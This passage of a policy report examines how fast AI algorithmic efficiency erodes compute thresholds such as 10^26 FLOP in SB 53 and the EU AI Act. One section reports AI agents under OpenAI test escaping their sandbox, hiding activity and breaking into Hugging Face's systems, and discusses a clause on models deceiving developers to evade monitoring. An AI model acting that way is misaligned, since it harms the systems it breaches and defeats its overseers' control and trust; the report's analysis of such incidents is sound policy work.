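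Both results come from the same trend, a growing share of spending on compute, but they measure the price of compute differently. The first uses the price of a single operation, which fell sharply, so companies bought more compute as it became cheaper, as they would if it could substitute for labor. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. That price rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent more on these experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

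Neither estimate is solid. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers the first from 2.58 to 0.89, across the threshold, although Whitfill and Wu describe the result as qualitatively similar. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year did not go into final training runs suggests a very different ratio, though the definitions may differ. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the slope if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it may well have changed over ten years.

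The assumption is especially damaging to the second estimate because it treats the number of near-frontier experiments as the same for every company and year. The data therefore contain no variation in the input whose importance the estimate is meant to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realize. A company could randomly give some of its teams more staff and others more compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies AI labor instead of human labor. It would be cheaper still for a company to ask its managers how much faster they would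 progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Forethought and Ho disagree about bottlenecks but give similar odds of large software gains. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute increases 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Ho estimates about a 15% chance of software progress of that size.

### Measuring the feedback from AI to research

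Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much a more capable model speeds up research as a whole, which avoids having to choose a value for σ. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where raising effective compute by roughly 15% adds about one point. If efficiency rises in proportion to research input, each new point must make research about 15% more productive for the next point to come as quickly. From productivity gains reported by AI engineers, they estimate that the actual effect has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By this calculation, AI progress cannot yet accelerate by itself, though the effect seems to be growing.

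The calculation uses a return to research of 1. If the return were 2.1, the value implied by tenfold yearly progress, the requirement would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Self-reported productivity is also a weak measure, since engineers may write code faster without making discoveries faster.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training involves two processes that each account for half the compute. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient and nobody improves the other, training still needs 50.5% of the original compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts that stall until AI can help with the remaining parts.

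### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Hardware limits would slow research less if AI systems could learn more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI system being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who had the same coding agent and budget but no AI advice. The best human attempt on each task was the baseline.

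A model's multiplier is how many times less compute it needed than the baseline to reach the same result. If an expert took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results doubled every 14.6 months both before and after that date.

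The models reached their results by combining and adapting known methods. An AI reviewer classified 540 of their final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. Jaffe and Sherburn see this as a reason progress might slow. However, the human submissions had no new components either, so the tasks may not require invention.

The models also benefited from clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Researchers at the frontier often have no reliable score. The models were worse than the best experts at telling real improvements from noise. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

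Forty hours on an H100 at full speed amount to about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly what the RMSNorm experiments took in 2019. TasteVal is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can discover what works in the largest models, but it resembles the conditions of researchers under a tight hardware cap. Opus 5.5 could offset part of such a cap by choosing better experiments. However, its multiplier measures time saved on the same chip and does not show that a smaller chip would work equally well. The 40 hours also exclude the compute for running the AI agents. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, with at most $100 going to the H100 and the rest to the agents. Researchers under a cap would need access to someone else's model or have to use some of their own chips to run one.

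Jaffe and Sherburn also put their results into the model by Cunningham and colleagues, assuming that the gains carry over to frontier research. If AI directed all experiments and companies spent nothing on human researchers, software progress would sustain its own acceleration for most plausible values of how much model improvements contribute to research. If a third of the spending still went to people, this would happen only for values in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

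## An estimate of capability growth at fixed compute

The measurements so far cover different periods and kinds of software, so combining them requires a common unit. If an efficiency factor A built up over n years, the average yearly factor is

g = A^(1/n)

MILP solvers became 50 times faster between 2001 and 2020, for example, which is 50^(1/20), or about 1.2 a year.

### Yearly factors and their biases

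| Measurement | Source | g | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best LP solvers, 2001–2020 | Koch and colleagues | 1.1 | Slightly high: the test problems favor new solvers |
| Best MILP solvers, 2001–2020 | Koch and colleagues | 1.2 | Low: omits problems that old solvers could not finish |
| CPLEX on MILPs, 1991–2008 | Bixby | 1.8 | High: multiplies the gains between versions |
| One production-planning LP, 1988–2003 | Bixby | 2.0 | Very high for a typical LP |
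| Small language models, 2019–2025 | Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.6 | Low: omits post-training |
| Language models extrapolated to large scale, 2012–2023 | Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Low for leading developers, high for fixed compute |
| Language models, mostly inference | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.5 | Low: one input omits most sources of progress |
| Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 | Low for leading developers, high for fixed compute |
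| Released models, mostly pre-training | Ho and colleagues | 6 | Unclear: depends on twelve models from Meta |
| All training, best guess | Epoch AI | 10 | High for fixed compute |
| Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | MIRI | 16–60 | High: includes distillation and a few extreme models |

The CPLEX figure would be 1.9 if the period ended in 2007, when the last version in the test came out. Comparing the first and last versions directly gives only 1.3 a year, which is probably too low because the first version failed to finish most of the models. The true rate for those years should be between 1.3 and 1.9.

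Most of the AI figures are affected by two opposite errors. Studies of pre-training understate what leading developers achieve because they leave out most of the gains from post-training. They also count gains that depended on growing training runs or on distilling a larger model. A developer with fixed compute and no larger model to learn from would not get these gains.

The first error could be large. Epoch AI lists an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training alone improves efficiency threefold a year. Anthropic gave no reasoning for it. If pre-training also contributes a factor of 3 and the two are independent, together they give a ninefold yearly improvement, close to Epoch AI's best guess of 10.

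The figure of 2.5 depends on the choice of inputs. It comes from a weighted average of the natural logarithms of four yearly gains. The price of running open-weight models (1.17) has half the weight. Pre-training (0.99), image classification (0.92) and the part of progress in model design that does not depend on scale (0.09) have one sixth each. The average is 0.92, and e^0.92 is 2.5. Without the last input, which excludes better data as well as the gains from scale, the result would be 3.0.

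MIRI's upper figure depends on very few models. Dropping two data points lowers it from about 58 to 44 times a year.

### How fast a compute threshold loses its effect

After t years, the compute needed for a given result has fallen by a factor of g^t. A threshold has in effect lost a factor of ten when g^t = 10, so

t = ln 10 ÷ ln g

| g | Time to lose a factor of ten | Efficiency gain after five years |
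|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 24 years | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 11–13 years | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 years | 8 |
| 2 | 3.3 years | 32 |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 240 |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 7,800 |
| 10 | 1 year | 100,000 |

(The range for 1.2 reflects rounding. The 50-fold MILP gain gives 11.8 years, and a g of exactly 1.2 gives 12.6.)

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If g is 3, a developer can use 10^25 FLOP about two years later to train a model as capable as one that took 10^26 when the law passed. After about four years, 10^24 FLOP is enough.

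Uncertainty about g matters most when progress is slow. If g is 1.5 instead of 1.2, the time falls by about seven years. If g is 10 instead of 6, it falls by less than four months, and a legislature would have to act within about a year in either case.

### From efficiency to capability

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigns 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting. The points have no meaning of their own, but the 20-point gap between these two models is a useful reference.

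The number of points that come with a tenfold increase in compute can be estimated in three steps:

1. Ho and colleagues, whose study uses an earlier version of the scale, found an average slope of 0.168 units for each unit of ln(compute). A tenfold increase therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units.
2. On their scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81 units and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. This gap of 0.84 units corresponds to about 20 points on the index, so one unit is about 24 points.
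3. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 0.39 × 24, or about 9 points.

If the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the reference model, the estimate is 11 points. Using the slope for each of the three Meta model families, instead of their average, gives estimates from 7 to 14. Cunningham and colleagues use a steeper relationship, in which 15% more effective compute adds one point, so a tenfold increase would add about 16. A range of 7 to 16 points is therefore reasonable.

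The second step agrees with the trend over time. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. On the older scale, Ho and colleagues found that the rate rose in the same month, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Dividing the rates in points by the rates in units gives 22 or 23 points per unit.

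Percentage scores are easier to interpret. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* found that above 10^24 FLOP, scores on the science test GPQA Diamond rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. Scores on the mathematics test MATH Level 5 rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter. These figures probably overstate the effect of compute, since models trained with more compute also tend to have better software. These rates of increase also cannot continue as scores approach 100%.

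### Low, central and high cases

If a tenfold increase in compute adds s points, a developer whose compute stays fixed gains s × log10(g) points a year. The table uses s = 9 and gives the results for s = 7 and s = 16 as a range.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly efficiency gain, g | 1.5 | 3 | 10 |
| Time for a threshold to lose a factor of ten | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
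| Index points gained per year at fixed compute | 1.6 | 4.3 | 9 |
| Range | 1.2–2.8 | 3.3–7.6 | 7–16 |
| Time to gain 20 points | 13 years | 5 years | 2 years |

The low case is close to what retraining experiments found for small models. It suits a developer with a small, fixed amount of compute and little access to modern post-training. The central case is near several estimates for language models. It assumes that the omitted gains from post-training roughly offset the gains that require growing compute, but nobody has measured whether they do. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the estimates near 3 agree only by coincidence, so their agreement adds little confidence. The high case is Epoch AI's best guess for all training.

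The trend at the frontier provides a check on these estimates. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so the best models should gain s × log10(5 × g) points a year. With s = 9, that is 8 points in the low case, 11 in the central case and 15 in the high case. The observed trend matched the low case before April 2024 and has matched the high case since.

This suggests that software at the leading companies has recently improved faster than in the central case. However, part of the acceleration came from reasoning models, which use more compute for each answer, and a developer with a fixed stock of chips could not run as many of them. The slope s is also uncertain. If it were 16, a g of only 1.7 would explain the recent 15 points a year. But compute growth alone would then have added 11 points a year before 2024, more than the 8 observed. This makes a slope of 16 unlikely but does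 not rule it out, because Epoch AI warns that estimates for models from before 2023 are especially uncertain.

Ho and colleagues' estimates for fixed compute fall mostly between the central and high cases. Their main method gives 0.3 units a year, or about 7 points. They also looked at how quickly the best models improved at 19 levels of training compute, including models within a factor of √2 of each level. The median was 0.4 units a year, or about 10 points, but the results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units, and some levels had only three or four models.

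It is therefore reasonable to expect a rival with a large but fixed stock of chips to gain 4 to 9 points a year. That is roughly 30 to 60% of the recent pace at the frontier, so the rival would keep improving while falling further behind.

### What would change the rate

**Frozen hardware.** If training runs stopped growing, developers would also lose the efficiency gains that depend on larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain they could explain, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose value grows with compute. The rest is a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, or 1.09 a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach the capability a threshold targets would take about 27 years to fall tenfold. That estimate leaves out better data, which reduced compute needs 12-fold in six years, or 1.5-fold a year, in the experiment published by Dwarkesh Podcast. Multiplying the two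 rates gives about 1.6 a year, close to the low case, excluding any gains from post-training.

A freeze would break sharply with the current trend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, fivefold yearly growth until 2030 would allow training runs about 3,000 times larger than those at the time of publication.

**Exhaustion of easy gains.** Some improvements can be made only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the examples of removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. Progress can stall once such gains are used up. The standard algorithms in LP solvers became about 1.7 times faster each year between 1988 and 2004, then hardly improved for a decade. Koch and colleagues see a milder slowdown in MILP solvers, where each new idea helps a smaller share of problems, although every release still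 brings significant gains.

Data could also become scarce. One argument is that AI systems will need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this and other bottlenecks would slow an AI-led acceleration but probably not stop it.

If AI systems take over more of the research, g could rise from year to year, and the formula would overestimate the time. If g were 3 in the first year and 10 in the second, a threshold would lose a factor of 30 in two years, compared with 9 if g stayed at 3.

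In 49% of the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI progress sustains its own acceleration on fixed hardware. The share is 0% among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. The paper warns that its inputs are too poor for the 49% to be read as a probability. A July 2026 report by Epoch AI adds another possible limit, since even millions of automated researchers would have to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

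AI already seems to speed up some of the work. Epoch AI found that on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025, contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed code that would normally take very high effort. A year later, the share was about 8%. This is evidence of faster programming, which may or may not lead to better training methods.

### Why solver history does not support a constant rate

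CPLEX became about 12 times faster on mixed-integer linear programs between 1997 and 2002, or 1.6-fold a year. Over the next ten years it became another 4.7 times faster, or 1.2-fold a year. Someone who extended the first trend in 2002 would have predicted a 144-fold gain by 2012, about 30 times the actual gain. The two estimates come from studies that used different test problems, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Experts made the opposite mistake in the mid-1980s, when they thought linear programming software had almost stopped improving.

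Such bursts happen partly because unused ideas accumulate, as they did before the 1998 version of CPLEX. Individual problems also tend to improve in stages. Koch and colleagues describe how a new algorithm usually makes an unsolvable MILP solvable, and then both software and hardware make solving it faster. Once the problem is easy, most further gains come from hardware. A field's average therefore depends on how many of its problems are at each stage.

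Language models have had similar jumps, such as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the arrival of reasoning models. The 2.1 years in the central case is best read as a long-run average. A single new method could cut the compute needed for some abilities tenfold within months, and several years of small gains could follow.

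## Compute thresholds in law and the models they cover

The US government first used 10^26 FLOP as a legal threshold in October 2023. If compute requirements have fallen threefold a year since then, a result that took 10^26 FLOP at the time now takes about 3 × 10^24. Three American states have since put the same threshold into their laws, while the European Union chose 10^25 FLOP. The evidence available by December 2026 was enough to check which models these thresholds cover.

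### Where the lines came from

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, required developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The threshold was lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. No known model had passed 10^26 at the time. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the general threshold would first affect the next generation of models. Both thresholds applied only until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished.

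| Rule | Line (FLOP) | What follows above the line |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological models) | Reports to the federal government, until January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | A presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Transparency reports and incident reporting, with further duties for large companies |
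| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | 10^26 | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting |

In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Such a model is presumed to pose systemic risks, but the developer can present evidence that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. It can change the threshold without a new law, and the AI Act lists algorithmic improvements as one reason for doing so.

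California's threshold is harder to change. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the same wording as in the executive order. A foundation model must be trained on broad data and be adaptable to many tasks, so the act excludes specialized biological models regardless of their training compute. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, are "large" frontier developers and must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

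Late amendments made the act more rigid. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the act covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, which the legislature does not have to follow.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that New York and Illinois followed California. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three states' laws, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If 10^26 is the wrong threshold, the mistake therefore affects more than one state.

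### Growing numbers of models above the line

Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkaran Kumar and Sam Manning similarly forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above the EU threshold of 10^25.

Falling costs explain part of the growth. If chips keep delivering 49% more performance per dollar each year, a training run of 10^26 FLOP will cost about a fifth as much in 2030 as in 2026. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about 600 times larger by then than today's, and many of the 200 models would be far from the frontier. The law firm Orrick warned of this in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), soon after SB 53 passed. The legislature had said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller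 companies behind the frontier.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made the same objection in November 2026 to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that compliance costs could give well-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller ones.

These costs should be modest in California. A developer with revenue below $500 million has to publish a short report with each new frontier model, listing facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It also has to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it does not need a safety framework. The burden is heavier in the EU, where every developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must meet the full set of duties unless it successfully contests the presumption.

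The forecasts may also be too high. Leading companies rarely publish their training compute, so forecasters depend on outside estimates, and Anthropic has disclosed that outsiders overestimated how much it used.

### Frontier models below the line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some had taken much less. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a rule based only on 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) summarized his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

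Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) credits the same figure to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who published an article on the company's training that day. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, cites a clarification by McCandlish that the count includes post-training. California's definition also includes post-training, so if the figure had covered only pre-training, some of these models might still have been above the legal threshold.

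Anthropic did not say which models it meant. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that several of the Opus models, the next size down, used less. Another forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, gives a guess of about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026. A threshold of 10^26 therefore probably still distinguishes the very largest models from the rest, but it no longer marks the line between frontier and ordinary models.

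Outsiders had little chance of knowing this. Four days before the disclosure, Sacks had put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. A hint had come in early 2025, when Anthropic told the researcher Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Mollick as adding that future models would be much bigger. Almost two years later, most new Claude models were still below the threshold.

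Most duties under SB 53 depend on the compute used to train each model. If Anthropic has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, it is a frontier developer and needs a safety framework for that model. But it can release a new Claude model below the threshold without a transparency report, and the act encourages but does not require it to report incidents involving that model. The whistleblower rules are broader and protect safety staff at a frontier developer who report dangers from any of its foundation models, including small ones. A company with no model above the threshold would have none of these duties, regardless of its revenue or how capable its models are.

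In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that also used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that this may require another law.

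A fixed compute threshold can thus be too low and too high at the same time. It falls a little further behind the largest training runs every year, so it covers more and more unremarkable models. Meanwhile, algorithmic progress lets developers reach a dangerous ability with compute further and further below the threshold. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

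The difference between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP also matters for detecting training runs by looking for large clusters. At 40% of rated speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, while a run of 10^25 would need about 2,900. backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring the largest clusters, since smaller clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

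### What goes into the count

Developers can honestly report different compute totals for the same model, depending on which stages of training they count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, while California's definition also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model is below the 10^26 threshold by Heim and Koessler's method but above it under California's definition, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. A model can also cross the threshold after its release if the developer keeps training it.

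Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on how its compute is counted. The usual estimate, 6 × N × D, multiplies six by the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training text (D). To save memory, some developers discard intermediate results during training and recompute them when needed, which raises the number of operations the chips perform to as much as about 8 × N × D. A model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula could therefore reach 1.07 × 10^26 if every operation were counted. SB 53 refers only to the "quantity of computing power" used and doesn't specify which method applies.

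How the threshold applies is less clear when one company modifies another's model. If the original took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a startup fine-tunes it with 10^22, the total is well above the threshold. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, at least the threshold amount of compute on the model. On this reading the startup is exempt, which is sensible if its changes are harmless, but a small amount of fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

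The total also excludes compute used for research. OpenAI's final training runs took about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024, according to the estimate cited earlier. A company could use 10^27 FLOP on experiments, find a much better method and then train its best model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The law would treat that model like any other trained with the same amount of compute.

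### Distillation and inference compute

Distillation creates a larger gap between the count and the model's abilities. Imagine a teacher model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The teacher model is just above the American threshold. The developer then has it write 1 trillion tokens of training text, which adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP at about 2 operations per parameter for each token. The developer then trains a student with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's text, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

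The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data toward a model's training compute. Even with that included, the student's total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold and less than a tenth of the American one, though the student may have learned much of what its teacher can do. The student is a new model rather than a modified version of the teacher, so on a plain reading of SB 53, the teacher's training compute does not count toward the student's total.

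The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. California's act has no such clause. Applying such a rule requires knowing where a developer's data came from, which is hard to establish if the developer secretly collected a rival model's outputs.

Inference compute creates a different problem because it is used after the count of training compute has ended. A reasoning model can work on a question for seconds or hours, and its owner can run one copy or thousands, without changing its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning is worth a tenfold increase in training compute on some tests, so a reasoning model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could match a non-reasoning model trained with 3 × 10^26 on those tests. Part of that improvement comes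 from reinforcement learning, which California counts toward its threshold, but the law does not count the extra compute used for each answer.

A developer's tests at the end of training cannot settle what a model will be able to do, because users may later give it better tools or let it work for longer. Regulators who want to account for this have to test the model repeatedly under realistic conditions, since training compute does not predict how people will use it.

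Even a complete count of training compute would not directly reflect better algorithms or data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pre-training loss as another possible basis for limits on AI development. Loss does reflect these improvements directly, but it measures only how well the model predicts text after pre-training. It therefore leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, including much of its ability to write code and solve scientific problems.

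### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, hid some of their activity and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At a hearing in August, a state emergency official said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The official apparently did not explain which threshold. McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold, IT之家 reports, but the text of the act suggests a different reason.

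A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The act recognizes four kinds:

- **Stolen or altered parameters.** Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
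- **Deception.** A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit such behavior do not count.

The clauses on parameters and loss of control require a death or injury, and none was reported at Hugging Face, so they don't apply. The act treats an autonomous cyberattack as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. No published account suggests harm of that size.

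The deception clause is less clear-cut because it requires no injury. KQED attributes the exclusion partly to the exception for evaluations. But OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so it is doubtful that the exception applied to the models' concealment. The state could still have decided that the concealment did not materially increase catastrophic risk, but it has not published any such reasoning.

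All four clauses also require a frontier model. OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of the models involved, so it is possible that one or more of them fell below 10^26 FLOP. Three things suggest that the compute line was not decisive:

1. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This explanation concerns the type of incident, not the size of the model.
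2. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. SB 1047 had the same compute line, but its definition of a safety incident depended on an increased risk of harm and did not require anyone to be hurt.
3. OpenAI's own proposal for strengthening SB 53 leaves the compute line alone. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports, the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information.

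The requirement for severe harm is therefore the most likely reason the incident was not reportable, and lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not by itself have changed that. In November the Governor of California announced recommendations that include broader incident reporting (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The incident is weak evidence against compute thresholds, although people now often cite it against them. McCandlish's disclosure is much stronger evidence.

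### Hooker's critique and the idea of a first filter

The best-known critique of these laws is Sara Hooker's 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that thresholds in their current form were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, distillation and techniques applied after training all let smaller models do more. Scaling laws predict a model's loss fairly well but are much worse at predicting which abilities will appear. Hooker also found little justification for the specific numbers governments had chosen.

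One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outperformed a year later. Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and the small Llama on about 15 trillion. Estimating compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the Llama model 7.2 × 10^23. The newer model therefore had about 1/22 of the parameters but still used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain in a year is still enough to undermine a fixed compute threshold within a few years.

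Heim and Koessler would accept most of these points, since they call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as an initial filter. They add that compute costs little to measure and is hard to reduce without losing performance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned from outside experts, also describes compute as an inexpensive initial screen that other evidence should supplement.

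Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80 to 90% of the performance of top models, which supports this defense. At any one time, models trained with far more compute tend to be more capable. But a law applies the same threshold for years, and Hooker doubted that the relationship between compute and capability is stable over time.

A compute threshold used as a first filter should be set low, because a dangerous model that it misses never reaches the later evaluations that could correct the error. Suppose regulators face 50 new models, five of which are dangerous. A low threshold that selects 30 models, including all five, leads to 25 unnecessary evaluations, but those evaluations can correct the false alarms. A high threshold that selects only four models, two of them dangerous, saves most of that work but leaves three dangerous models that nobody has to examine.

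By this standard, the 10^26 FLOP threshold is failing. If most of a leading company's models from 2026 fall below it, including some at the frontier, it does not identify the models that deserve a closer look. Counting only pre-training compute, as Heim and Koessler advised, could only have put more of them below the threshold. One of their practical arguments, that training compute can be verified, has also proved weaker than it seemed. A cloud provider or an inspector with access to company records may be able to verify it, but the public and many policymakers had wrong figures until a company volunteered the right ones.

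The European threshold has covered frontier models better, partly because it is ten times lower. Anthropic's statement does not indicate that any frontier Claude model took less than 10^25 FLOP. But the threshold has missed at least one model close to the frontier, DeepSeek-V3, which was released in December 2024 and took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission could designate such a model anyway, and developers of harmless models above the threshold can contest their status. This is close to what Heim and Koessler had in mind. In California, by contrast, a model below the threshold faces no further test, so the threshold serves as the only filter rather than an initial one.

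Hooker's critique has therefore held up against the 10^26 laws as written. Heim and Koessler's defense holds up for a lower threshold that regulators can change, combined with some way to cover capable models below it. California's first formal opportunity to reconsider its definitions is a set of recommendations due by January 1, 2027, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department must consider whether developers can know before training begins that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. It accepted public comments only until June 1, 2026, six months before Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its new models had used.

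## Chip export controls and Chinese AI developers

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, while American companies have bought as many as they could get. This looks like a natural experiment on how far software can make up for scarce hardware. A rival with a large but fixed stock of chips should gain roughly 4 to 9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while frontier developers gain about 15. If Chinese developers' stock had been fixed in this way, their lag behind the frontier would have grown by five to nine months every year.

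Chinese developers' stock of chips kept growing under the export controls, the rules changed almost every year, and the developers could read American research and use American models throughout. Their results under these leaky and shifting controls therefore cannot show what they would have achieved with no controls or with tight ones.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

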